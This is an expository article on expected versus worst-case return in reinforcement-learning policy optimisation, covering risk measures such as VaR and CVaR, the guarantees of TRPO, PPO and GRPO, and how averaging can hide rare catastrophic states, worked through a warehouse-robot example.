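# Expected return and worst-case return in policy optimisation

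## Returns as distributions, and the different meanings of worst case

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train language models. Policy optimisation directly adjusts the program's policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and the optimiser repeatedly changes its parameters to increase the reward.

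In policy optimisation, "more return" nearly always means more return on average. The best-known guarantees, those of trust-region methods, are only that this average will not fall from one update to the next. The average can hold steady or rise while a small share of runs goes disastrously, and those runs also affect whoever deploys the policy. Other methods therefore target bad outcomes directly, but their targets differ, partly because researchers use "worst case" to mean several different things.

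### The return and its average

A Markov decision process, first formulated by Richard Bellman in the 1950s, can describe a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse. The robot's state is its position and sensor readings, and its actions are the moves it can make. After each action, the robot receives a reward and enters a new state, which depends only on the previous state, the action and chance. One complete run, from picking up the parcel to the end of the trip, is an episode. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the record of an episode's states, actions and rewards.

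The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Warehouse trips are short, so let $\gamma=1$.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 110 for a delivery. The short route takes 10 steps and crosses a loading bay full of forklifts. The long route takes 25 steps and avoids the bay. A policy called Fast always takes the short route. Its return is 100, except that one crossing in 1,000 ends in a collision, with a return of −10,000. A policy called Careful always takes the long route, and its return is always 85.

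Fast makes the same choice every time, but its return is still random because the forklifts are random. The expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$, is the average return over all the episodes that policy $\pi$ could produce. It is $0.999\times100+0.001\times(-10{,}000)=89.9$ for Fast and 85 for Careful, so a method that maximises $J$ picks Fast.

Most algorithms break $J$ into averages attached to single states. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

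$$A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s),$$

which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, explains as the benefit of picking $a$ once and then switching back to $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. At the fork between the two routes, Careful has a value of 85. Turning into the bay has an action value of 89.9, since from there the only way on is across. Its advantage is therefore +4.9, and an optimiser that starts from Careful and follows positive advantages will send the robot into the bay. That 4.9 is the average of a gain of 15 points in 999 crossings and a loss of 10,085 points in one.

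*Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that maximising $J$ gives no control over the individual returns a policy produces. The reason for using it anyway is largely mathematical. Averages combine linearly, so the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow, and an algorithm can solve a long problem one step at a time. Tail measures do not combine linearly. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) points out that the average of the worst episodes does not behave linearly when a policy randomises between two strategies.

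### Variance, quantile, tail average and minimum

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) starts by treating the return as a distribution, and $J$ is one of many summaries of that distribution.

The oldest remedy for the blindness of the mean is to subtract a penalty for spread. Variance, $\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[(R-J)^2]$, is the average squared distance from the mean. For Fast it comes to about 101,908, which makes the standard deviation (its square root) about 319; for Careful both are 0. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), the paper that gave the subject its name, maximised a "certain equivalent", the sure amount that a decision maker would accept in exchange for the random return. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, write this criterion with an exponential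 function, and show that it approximates the mean less a multiple of the variance:

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda R}\right]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\frac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

A positive $\lambda$ expresses aversion to risk. The approximation holds when $\lambda$ is small, and more extreme outcomes require a smaller $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.0001$, Fast scores 82.6 under the exponential criterion and 84.8 under the approximation, so both narrowly favour Careful. At $\lambda=0.001$, the scores are about −3,130 and 39. The exponential criterion depends on all the moments of the distribution, and for a rare, enormous loss the moments beyond the variance contribute most of its value.

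Variance also penalises returns above the mean as heavily as those below it, one of several weaknesses listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). A policy that returns 79.8 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 10,179.8 in the remaining one has exactly the same mean and variance as Fast, but its worst episode is only slightly worse than a trip with Careful.

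Quantiles look at one side only. The value-at-risk, or VaR, at risk level $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\inf\{x:\Pr(R\le x)\ge\alpha\},$$

the value that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest. (Finance papers usually count losses as positive and flip the sign.) For Fast at $\alpha=5\%$, the probability of a return of −10,000 or less is 0.1%, which falls short of 5%, so the quantile lies at the next possible value: 100. The 5% VaR of Fast is higher than its mean. The catastrophe has vanished from the measure altogether, and it would stay out of sight if a collision cost ten million points. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, make the general complaint that VaR takes no account of how severe a damaging event is.

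They also object that the VaR of combined risks can be worse than the sum of their separate VaRs. In the warehouse, the probability of at least one collision over 51 independent deliveries by Fast is just under 5%, and the 5% VaR of the total return is 5,100. With one more delivery, the probability passes 5% and the VaR of the total drops to −4,900. Whether a quantile reflects the collision risk can therefore depend on whether someone computes it per trip or per week.

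Conditional value-at-risk, CVaR, replaces the edge of the tail by the average inside it. Writing $q$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$, the definition that Křetínský and Meggendorfer use is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf 1_{\{R<q\}}\big]+\big(\alpha-\Pr(R<q)\big)\,q\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{\{R<q\}}$ equals 1 when the return lies below $q$ and 0 otherwise. The first term collects everything below the quantile. The second fills up the tail with outcomes at the quantile itself until the tail holds exactly the fraction $\alpha$. In plain numbers: out of 1,000 typical episodes of Fast, the worst 5% are 50 episodes, one collision and 49 ordinary deliveries, and their average is $(-10{,}000+49\times100)/50=-102$.

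Many papers write CVaR more simply as $\mathbb{E}[R\mid R\le q]$, the mean of all returns at or below the quantile; Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, do so. When returns vary continuously the two formulas agree. For Fast they do not. Every return of Fast is at most 100, so the condition excludes nothing and the short formula gives 89.9, the ordinary mean. Anyone who applies it to a task with a few discrete outcomes can miss the tail that CVaR is supposed to measure. A version due to Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids the trap, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes for losses, because it needs no assumption of continuity. For returns it reads

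$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_{t}\Big\{t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(t-R)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(t-R)_+$ is the shortfall below $t$, or zero if there is none. Setting $t=100$ gives $100-20\times0.001\times10{,}100=-102$ again.

As $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR moves from the mean towards the minimum. For Fast it equals $100-10.1/\alpha$ at every risk level from 0.1% up, which gives 89.9 at 100%, −102 at 5%, −910 at 1% and −10,000 at 0.1%. Careful has the better CVaR at any risk level below about 67%, so preferring it does not depend on choosing 5%. Fast's VaR stays at 100 until the risk level reaches 0.1%, where it drops by 10,100 points at once. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the tail average, which they call Expected Shortfall, never jumps like this as the level changes. Since the average of the tail cannot exceed the tail's upper edge, a lower bound on CVaR is also a lower bound on VaR.

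The minimum return is $\sup\{x:\Pr(R<x)=0\}$, the highest value that the return never falls below, leaving aside events of probability zero. It does not depend on how likely the worst outcome is. For Fast it is −10,000, and it would be the same if the robot collided once in a billion trips, although the 5% CVaR would then be within a thousandth of a point of 100. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this criterion to the field under the name minimax and warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions. García and Fernández reproduce his example, in which one policy has a mean of 311 and a worst outcome of 44, while the other returns 310 every time (apart from a small term common to both). Maximising the mean selects the first policy, which returns one point more on average but can return 266 less than the second.

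Heger's algorithm, $\hat Q$-learning, keeps an estimate for each action in each state and compares it with what the latest step suggests:

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The estimate can only move down, so one bad transition marks an action for good. García and Fernández report that Gaskett (2003) tried the method on a simulated cliff walk with random slips and found a pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), likewise judged the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Heger himself had proposed a softer version that disregards returns below a threshold if their combined probability is less than $\alpha$. That is a quantile, and with any $\alpha$ above 0.1% it makes Fast look safe again.

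| Measure | Fast | Careful | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, $J$ | 89.9 | 85 | Fast |
| Standard deviation | 319 | 0 | Careful |
| 5% VaR | 100 | 85 | Fast |
| 5% CVaR | −102 | 85 | Careful |
| Minimum | −10,000 | 85 | Careful |

Mean and CVaR can favour different policies even when the numbers are less lopsided than these. Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which the shortest path to the goal crosses a guarded zone. The guard is present in 20% of episodes and charges a random toll that averages 32 points. Reaching the goal earns 16 points. An agent that always crosses the zone loses only 6.4 points per episode to the toll on average, but about 76 points in the 5% of episodes with the highest tolls. As a result, the short path has the best mean return, but the long path has the best CVaR.

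### Worst over what?

All of these measures summarise a distribution of returns, but they do not specify what varies from one return to the next. "Worst case" may mean the worst over random outcomes within one environment, over start states, over possible environments, or over errors from limited data. A guarantee about one of these does not by itself imply anything about the others.

The table describes chance within one environment. The warehouse, the starting point and the policy stay fixed, the collision probability is exactly 0.001, and some trips still end in a crash. García and Fernández call this inherent uncertainty. The remedy is a different policy, since better knowledge of the warehouse does not remove the uncertainty.

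The same overall distribution of returns can arise even when the risk differs greatly between start states. Suppose that Fast's collisions happen only on trips that begin during a shift change, which make up 1% of all trips, and that one in ten of those trips ends in a crash. The overall collision rate is still 0.001, and the figures in the table don't change. Yet the expected return of a trip that begins during a shift change is −910, while a trip that begins at any other time always returns 100. Zhao and colleagues split the variance of the return into the average variance within each start state and the variance between the start states' means. Here about 90% of the variance lies within start states and 10% between them. The distinction is useful when the robot can observe the clock, because a policy that goes round the bay during shift changes and crosses it otherwise never crashes and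 averages 99.85, which is better than both Fast and Careful.

A different warehouse, or the same one with heavier traffic, is a different environment. Robust methods specify an uncertainty set, the environments that might be the real one, and usually maximise the expected return in the worst of them. If the collision probability could lie anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.0012, Fast still averages 87.9 in the worst environment of the set and beats Careful, even though it sometimes crashes. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that robust reinforcement learning does not address how steady a policy's performance is within a single environment. Fast's 5% CVaR of −102 holds only for a collision probability of 0.001. At 0.002 the CVaR is −304, and the mean falls to 79.8, below that of Careful.

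A condition counts as chance if it varies randomly between episodes, and as part of the environment if it stays fixed. Greenberg and colleagues describe variation in the conditions of their maze as epistemic, meaning uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, but the guard's presence changes at random from one episode to the next, so it counts as chance in their CVaR. If the guard were either always there or never there, that would be a fact about the environment.

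The two are also exactly related, because the 5% CVaR equals the lowest mean the policy could have if the probability of each outcome could rise to at most twenty times its stated value. For Fast that means a collision rate of 0.02, and $0.02\times(-10{,}000)+0.98\times100=-102$. A CVaR guarantee is therefore a robust guarantee, but only for the set of distorted probabilities that the risk level defines, and a real change of warehouse may fall outside that set.

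Finally, the engineer doesn't know that the probability of a collision is 0.001. She has only recorded episodes, or a model fitted to them, and García and Fernández warn that errors in models learned from noisy or insufficient data can have fatal consequences in physical systems. If she tests Fast on 1,000 independent trips, the chance that she sees no collision is about 37%. Her sample would then have a mean, 5% VaR, 5% CVaR and minimum of 100, compared with 85 for Careful, and both policies would have a standard deviation of zero, so nothing in the table would count against Fast. More trips reduce this sampling error, but they don't account for changes in the warehouse after the test. Statistical procedures express the remaining sampling error as a confidence level, which is the probability, given the randomness of the data, that the procedure's claim holds. In "With 95% confidence, the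 5% CVaR is at least 80", the 5% is a share of episodes and the 95% is a share of the data sets that the engineer might have collected.

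## What policy-gradient and trust-region methods guarantee

The most widely used training methods raise the expected return $J$ in small steps. Their theory concerns how far a policy can change in one step before data from the old policy no longer predict the new policy's performance.

### The gradient of an average

A policy-gradient method estimates how $J$ would change if each parameter of the policy network changed slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that raises $J$. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, so that $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. The parameters affect how likely a trajectory is, but not the return that it earns. Since $\nabla P_\theta=P_\theta\nabla\log P_\theta$,

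$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The last step works because $P_\theta(\tau)$ is a product of the start state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. The result is the score-function gradient, also called REINFORCE. An engineer can estimate it without a model of the warehouse by running the policy and averaging the expression in brackets over the recorded episodes.

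Weighting by the whole return makes the estimate noisy. An action cannot affect the rewards that came before it, so those can go. Subtracting the state's value $V_\pi(s_t)$ also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions. What remains is an estimate of the advantage. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues give the most common estimator as

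$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where the hats mark averages and estimates from a finite batch.

If the warehouse robot picks its route by tossing a fair coin, its expected return is 87.45. An ordinary crossing of the loading bay returns 12.55 points more than that, and a collision returns 10,087.45 points less. One collision therefore lowers the probability of choosing the bay about 800 times as much as one ordinary crossing raises it. But there are 999 ordinary crossings for every collision, so on average the update makes the robot more likely to choose the bay.

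### Predicting one policy from another's data

The gradient gives a direction but no distance. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues warn that taking many steps on the same batch often changes the policy destructively. To choose a distance, one has to compare the expected returns of two different policies, and the performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), does so exactly:

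$$J(\pi')=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The proof uses the fact that the advantage $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum of these terms over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R(\tau)-V_\pi(s_0)$. The average of $R(\tau)$ over episodes of $\pi'$ is $J(\pi')$, and the average of $V_\pi(s_0)$ is $J(\pi)$ because both policies have the same distribution of start states.

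Grouping the terms by state gives

$$J(\pi')=J(\pi)+\sum_s\rho_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}(s)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi')$ is the state-visitation distribution of the new policy, here without the scaling that would make it sum to 1. This is where the difficulty lies. The advantages describe the old policy, and the engineer has data on them, but the weights say how often the *new* policy visits each state. She would have to run every candidate policy to find out. The usual way round is to put the old policy's visits in their place, which gives the surrogate objective

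$$L_\pi(\pi')=J(\pi)+\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_\pi(s,a).$$

*Safe Policy Iteration* argues that similar policies visit similar states, so one policy's action values estimate the other's performance well.

The substitution fails in a busier warehouse. Suppose one crossing in 100 now ends in a collision, which lowers the expected return of a crossing to −1. A robot that first waits for 5 steps at the stop line at the bay's entrance always crosses safely, for a return of 95. The old policy takes the long route, for a return of 85, but would wait if it reached the line. Turning into the bay therefore has an advantage of +10, and driving past the line has an advantage of −96. If a new policy turns in with probability $p$ and then drives on with probability $q$, its expected return is $85+10p-96pq$. The surrogate is only $85+10p$, because the old policy never reaches the line.

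When $p$ and $q$ are both 0.1, the surrogate is 86 and the true value is 85.04, so the update still helps a little. When both are 0.5, the surrogate rises to 90 but the true value falls to 66. One network controls both decisions, so an update that changes the first can easily change the second. The surrogate and $J$ have the same value and gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other, but it is hard to know how small the step must be.

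### From mixtures to a penalty on change

Kakade and Langford's answer, conservative policy iteration, was to blend policies. Given a candidate $\pi'$ that mostly picks better actions than $\pi$, the new policy follows $\pi'$ with a small probability $m$ at each step and $\pi$ otherwise. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) use in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the guarantee is

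$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,m^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi'$ has in any state. The penalty grows with $m^2$ because the surrogate already accounts for the first departure from the old policy. Errors come from episodes with two or more, such as turning into the bay and then driving past the line.

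Kakade and Langford also calculate a safe value of $m$. They scale returns to lie between 0 and the largest reward, and define $\mathbb{A}$ as the average advantage of $\pi'$ across the states the old policy visits. If the largest reward is 1, setting $m=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\mathbb{A}=0.1$, the new policy may take only one step in 4,000 from $\pi'$, and the guaranteed gain is at least 0.125 points when unscaled returns range from 0 to 100.

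Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies. They replaced $m$ by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities, in the state where it is largest. The square of this distance never exceeds the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')[s]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)},$$

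so they arrived at

$$J(\pi')\ge L_\pi(\pi')-C\max_sD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')[s],\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

Call the right-hand side $M_i(\pi')$ when the current policy is $\pi_i$. At $\pi'=\pi_i$ the divergence is zero and the surrogate equals $J(\pi_i)$, so $M_i(\pi_i)=J(\pi_i)$. If $\pi_{i+1}$ maximises $M_i$, then

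$$J(\pi_{i+1})\ge M_i(\pi_{i+1})\ge M_i(\pi_i)=J(\pi_i).$$

The first inequality is the bound. The second holds because the current policy is one of the candidates, so the maximiser scores at least as high. Repeating the update therefore never lowers $J$.

### The price of the proven step

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so that no return can exceed 100, and let $\epsilon=1$. This is kind to the bound, since advantages could in principle be as large as 100. Then

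$$C=\frac{4\times1\times0.99}{0.01^2}=39{,}600,$$

and an update with a maximum KL of 0.01 costs 396 points. A policy that close to the old one can raise the surrogate by about 14 points at most. The theorem then promises, in the best case, that $J$ will not fall by more than about 382 points, on a scale where it cannot fall by more than 100. That is no promise at all.

Sharper constants do not make the guarantee useful here. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version with half the constant and a tighter link between total variation and KL, which together reduce the penalty to 99 points. The original bound can certify an improvement in this example only if the maximum KL stays below about 0.000013, and it can guarantee a gain of at most about 0.13 points per update.

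Schulman, Levine and colleagues say that the penalty coefficient from their proof leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments, and maximises the surrogate within that limit. The limit applies to the average KL over the states that the old policy visited, since a separate constraint for every state would be unworkable. TRPO estimates the advantages from sampled episodes.

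"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test a limit on the maximum KL divergence against a limit on the average only on cart-pole, a small balancing task, where the maximum version learned somewhat more slowly. On simulated swimming, hopping and walking, TRPO found the best solutions, while an earlier method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards. These results are good evidence for limiting the KL divergence but weaker evidence that the limit preserves the theorem's guarantee, particularly since the learning curves show total reward averaged over five runs.

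Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the average KL does not limit the maximum. Their counterexample is a policy that changes a lot in one rare state and stays the same everywhere else. Under TRPO's limit of 0.01, a state that accounts for 1% of visits could have a KL of 1, which is enough for an action's probability to drop from 90% to about 24%. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that a similar problem affects actions, because a few of them can become many times more probable than under the old policy even when the KL is small.

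Even infinite data would not close the gap entirely, because approximation errors can still corrupt the policy updates. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still lacks versions that keep its step-by-step guarantee when a network or other approximation replaces an exact table of values.

### PPO and GRPO

TRPO's constrained step is expensive to compute. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper, uses ordinary gradient steps on a modified surrogate. Let $w_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises

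$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.2$, an action with a positive advantage earns no further credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and an action with a negative advantage earns none once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of the old value. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full penalty.

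The clipped objective, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues call a pessimistic bound, is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on $J$, and the surrogate can lie far above $J$. Clipping also does not limit how far the policy can move. It removes the incentive to move a sampled action's ratio any further, but updates for other actions can still move it because they share the same parameters. In the first update on a hopping task, the KL divergence from the initial policy was about 0.02, twice TRPO's limit.

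In practice clipping helps a great deal. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained on seven simulated robots with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With $c=0.2$ the average score was 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the surrogate with neither safeguard scored −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one robot. Each run's score was the mean reward of its last 100 episodes, so the comparison does not show how bad the worst of those episodes were.

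PPO usually needs a second network to estimate values. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models, does without one. In this setting the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

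$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each token of a correct answer then gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58, whether or not that token affected the outcome.

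GRPO applies PPO's clipping to these advantages. Its standard objective, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out in *ETR*, also subtracts a KL penalty towards a reference model. This penalty differs from a trust region because it discourages the policy from drifting away from one fixed model throughout training, whereas the theorem concerns the distance between one policy and the next.

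| | Advantages | Where it limits change | Size of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Exact | Every state | Penalty $C$, from the proof |
| TRPO | Estimated from episodes | Average over visited states | KL of 0.01, by experiment |
| PPO | Estimated, usually with a value network | Incentive on sampled actions | Clip range, often 0.2, by experiment |
| GRPO | One per response, from its group | Incentive on sampled tokens | Clip range, often 0.2, by experiment |

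Researchers now tune the clip range to speed up learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed range cuts off the most informative updates, so they widen it for responses with large advantages and for prompts that the model solves about half the time. On one model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on four sets of maths problems rose from 47.1% to 51.5%. Their settings let the range reach 0.4, which takes the method further from the step size for which improvement is proven.

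### Trust regions in language-model training

Text generation usually has no discounting ($\gamma=1$), which would make the constant $C$ infinite, so Qi and colleagues derive a replacement that depends on the response length, $T$ tokens, instead of the discount factor. The penalty becomes $2\xi T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest total variation distance, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. They also prove a version that needs only the average distance, summed over the tokens of a response, with a penalty of $4\xi$ times that sum. Because the surrogate's predicted gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, this second version can limit how far $J$ falls but cannot guarantee that it rises.

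Li and colleagues calculate the first kind of bound for a response of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token. The possible error is 1,677, against a maximum reward of 1. Their own tighter bounds reduce it to 4.1 under favourable assumptions. They describe this result as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but that is generous, because on these figures it guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain about four times the maximum reward. When they trained a model, they set the maximum KL at 0.05 per token, 500 times the value in the calculation.

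Li and colleagues' method, trust region masking, discards any response in which a token's KL exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that the guarantee also requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, including those that no sampled response contains. The bound applies only if this condition holds, in which case masking has nothing to remove. They suggest using the share of accepted responses to check the condition, though a high share cannot rule out a violation in a rare context.

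Clipping also fits language models badly because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the ratio for one sampled token is a very noisy estimate of how much the whole distribution has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is about 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens.

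The old policy also does not exactly match the theory's assumptions, because one program usually generates the responses and another computes the updates. Small numerical differences between the programs produce different probabilities from identical parameters. Li and colleagues note that in models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, such a difference can change the route and reduce a probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

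Qi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Training eventually collapsed without any trust region. It also collapsed in a version that measured change from recomputed probabilities instead of those that had generated the text. They then blocked only updates that had cut the probability of a token in a below-average response by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them was enough to keep training stable. Training was not stable when they blocked only cuts of 0.8 or more.

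This makes a strong practical case for limiting change, though the experiment that isolated the harmful updates used one small model. Qi and colleagues' own algorithm limits updates by an estimate of the total change in the distribution, and *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that pulls each token's distribution back within a KL limit. Neither method restores the theorem's guarantee. Dropping a token from an update leaves the two policies exactly as far apart as before, as Li and colleagues observe, and a projection at sampled tokens does not check unsampled contexts. *BandPO* (2026) describes the theory of clipping in language-model training as still under-explored.

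### The guaranteed quantity

Stated in full, the theorem requires exact advantages, a maximum KL over every state, the penalty $C$ and an exact solution of each maximisation. Under those conditions, $J(\pi_{i+1})\ge J(\pi_i)$ after every update, where

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\;s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tr_t\Big].$$

The outer average is over start states, drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The inner average is over the policy's random actions and the random transitions of a single environment, with probabilities $P$. The expected return from a particular start state may fall, provided that gains from other start states make up for it. Exact policy iteration, the classical method for problems small enough to tabulate, never lowers the expected return from any state, which is a stronger guarantee.

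Kakade and Langford worried that $J$ barely changes when the policy improves in states it seldom visits, and proposed starting training episodes from a more even spread of states. This changes the weights in the outer average, but the guarantee still concerns an average. Zhao and colleagues' method subtracts a multiple of the variance, and setting that multiple to zero recovers TRPO's objective. In the original warehouse, updates that gradually move the robot from Careful to Fast satisfy the guarantee at every step, as $J$ rises from 85 to 89.9.

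## How a rising average can hide catastrophic states

A policy update can raise the expected return $J$ and still make the policy far worse in some states, because $J$ weights each state by how often it occurs. This would be true even with unlimited data. Real training makes the problem worse because batches miss rare events, normalisation and clipping weaken the response to those that are sampled, and a network can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. As a result, an algorithm can settle on a dangerous policy that doesn't even maximise expected return.

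### Averaging over states

Suppose the warehouse robot starts 999 trips in 1,000 on a dry floor, state $s_1$, and the remaining one on a wet floor, $s_2$. Its policy has a value of 80 in both states. An update makes the robot drive slightly faster everywhere. This saves a step on the dry floor, where the value rises to 81. On the wet floor the robot now skids and collides on about 9% of trips, each with a return of −10,000, and the value drops to −800. The expected return goes from 80 to

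$$0.999\times81+0.001\times(-800)\approx80.12,$$

so the update satisfies the monotonic-improvement guarantee. A gain of one point on the dry floor can pay for a loss of up to 999 points on the wet one, and the next update can make the same trade again. Ten such updates in a row would take the two values to 90 and −8,720, with $J$ at 81.2.

Performance on wet floors gets worse as a side effect, because the same network controls the robot on both kinds of floor and nearly all the data used for the update come from dry floors.

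Kakade and Langford worried that small weights make the expected return "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". Small weights also hide deterioration at those states. Kakade and Langford's remedy is to spread the start states more evenly, using what they call a restart distribution. If half the training trips began on a wet floor, the update would lower the average from 80 to −359.5, and an algorithm that guaranteed improvement would reject it. Even raising the wet floor's weight from 0.001 to 0.0012 would be enough to make the algorithm reject the update.

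The engineer needs a simulator, or some other way to place the robot in a chosen state, and she has to know that wet floors matter. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than learning from one unbroken stream of experience. Improvement under the even weighting also doesn't guarantee improvement under the real one. They suggest training on a mixture of the two, but do not prove that this raises both averages.

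### Events that a batch misses

A batch of $N$ independent episodes has probability $(1-p)^N$ of missing an event that occurs with probability $p$ in each episode. A batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 event, a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 event and a 99% chance of missing a one-in-100,000 event. Wet-floor collisions happen on about one trip in 11,400, so 92% of batches contain none. In those batches every trip returns 81, and the engineer's learning curve shows a gain of 1 point, but the true gain is 0.12.

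Successful training also makes the problem harder. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard methods directly reduce the probability of a bad output only when they sample it, so these updates become rarer as the model improves.

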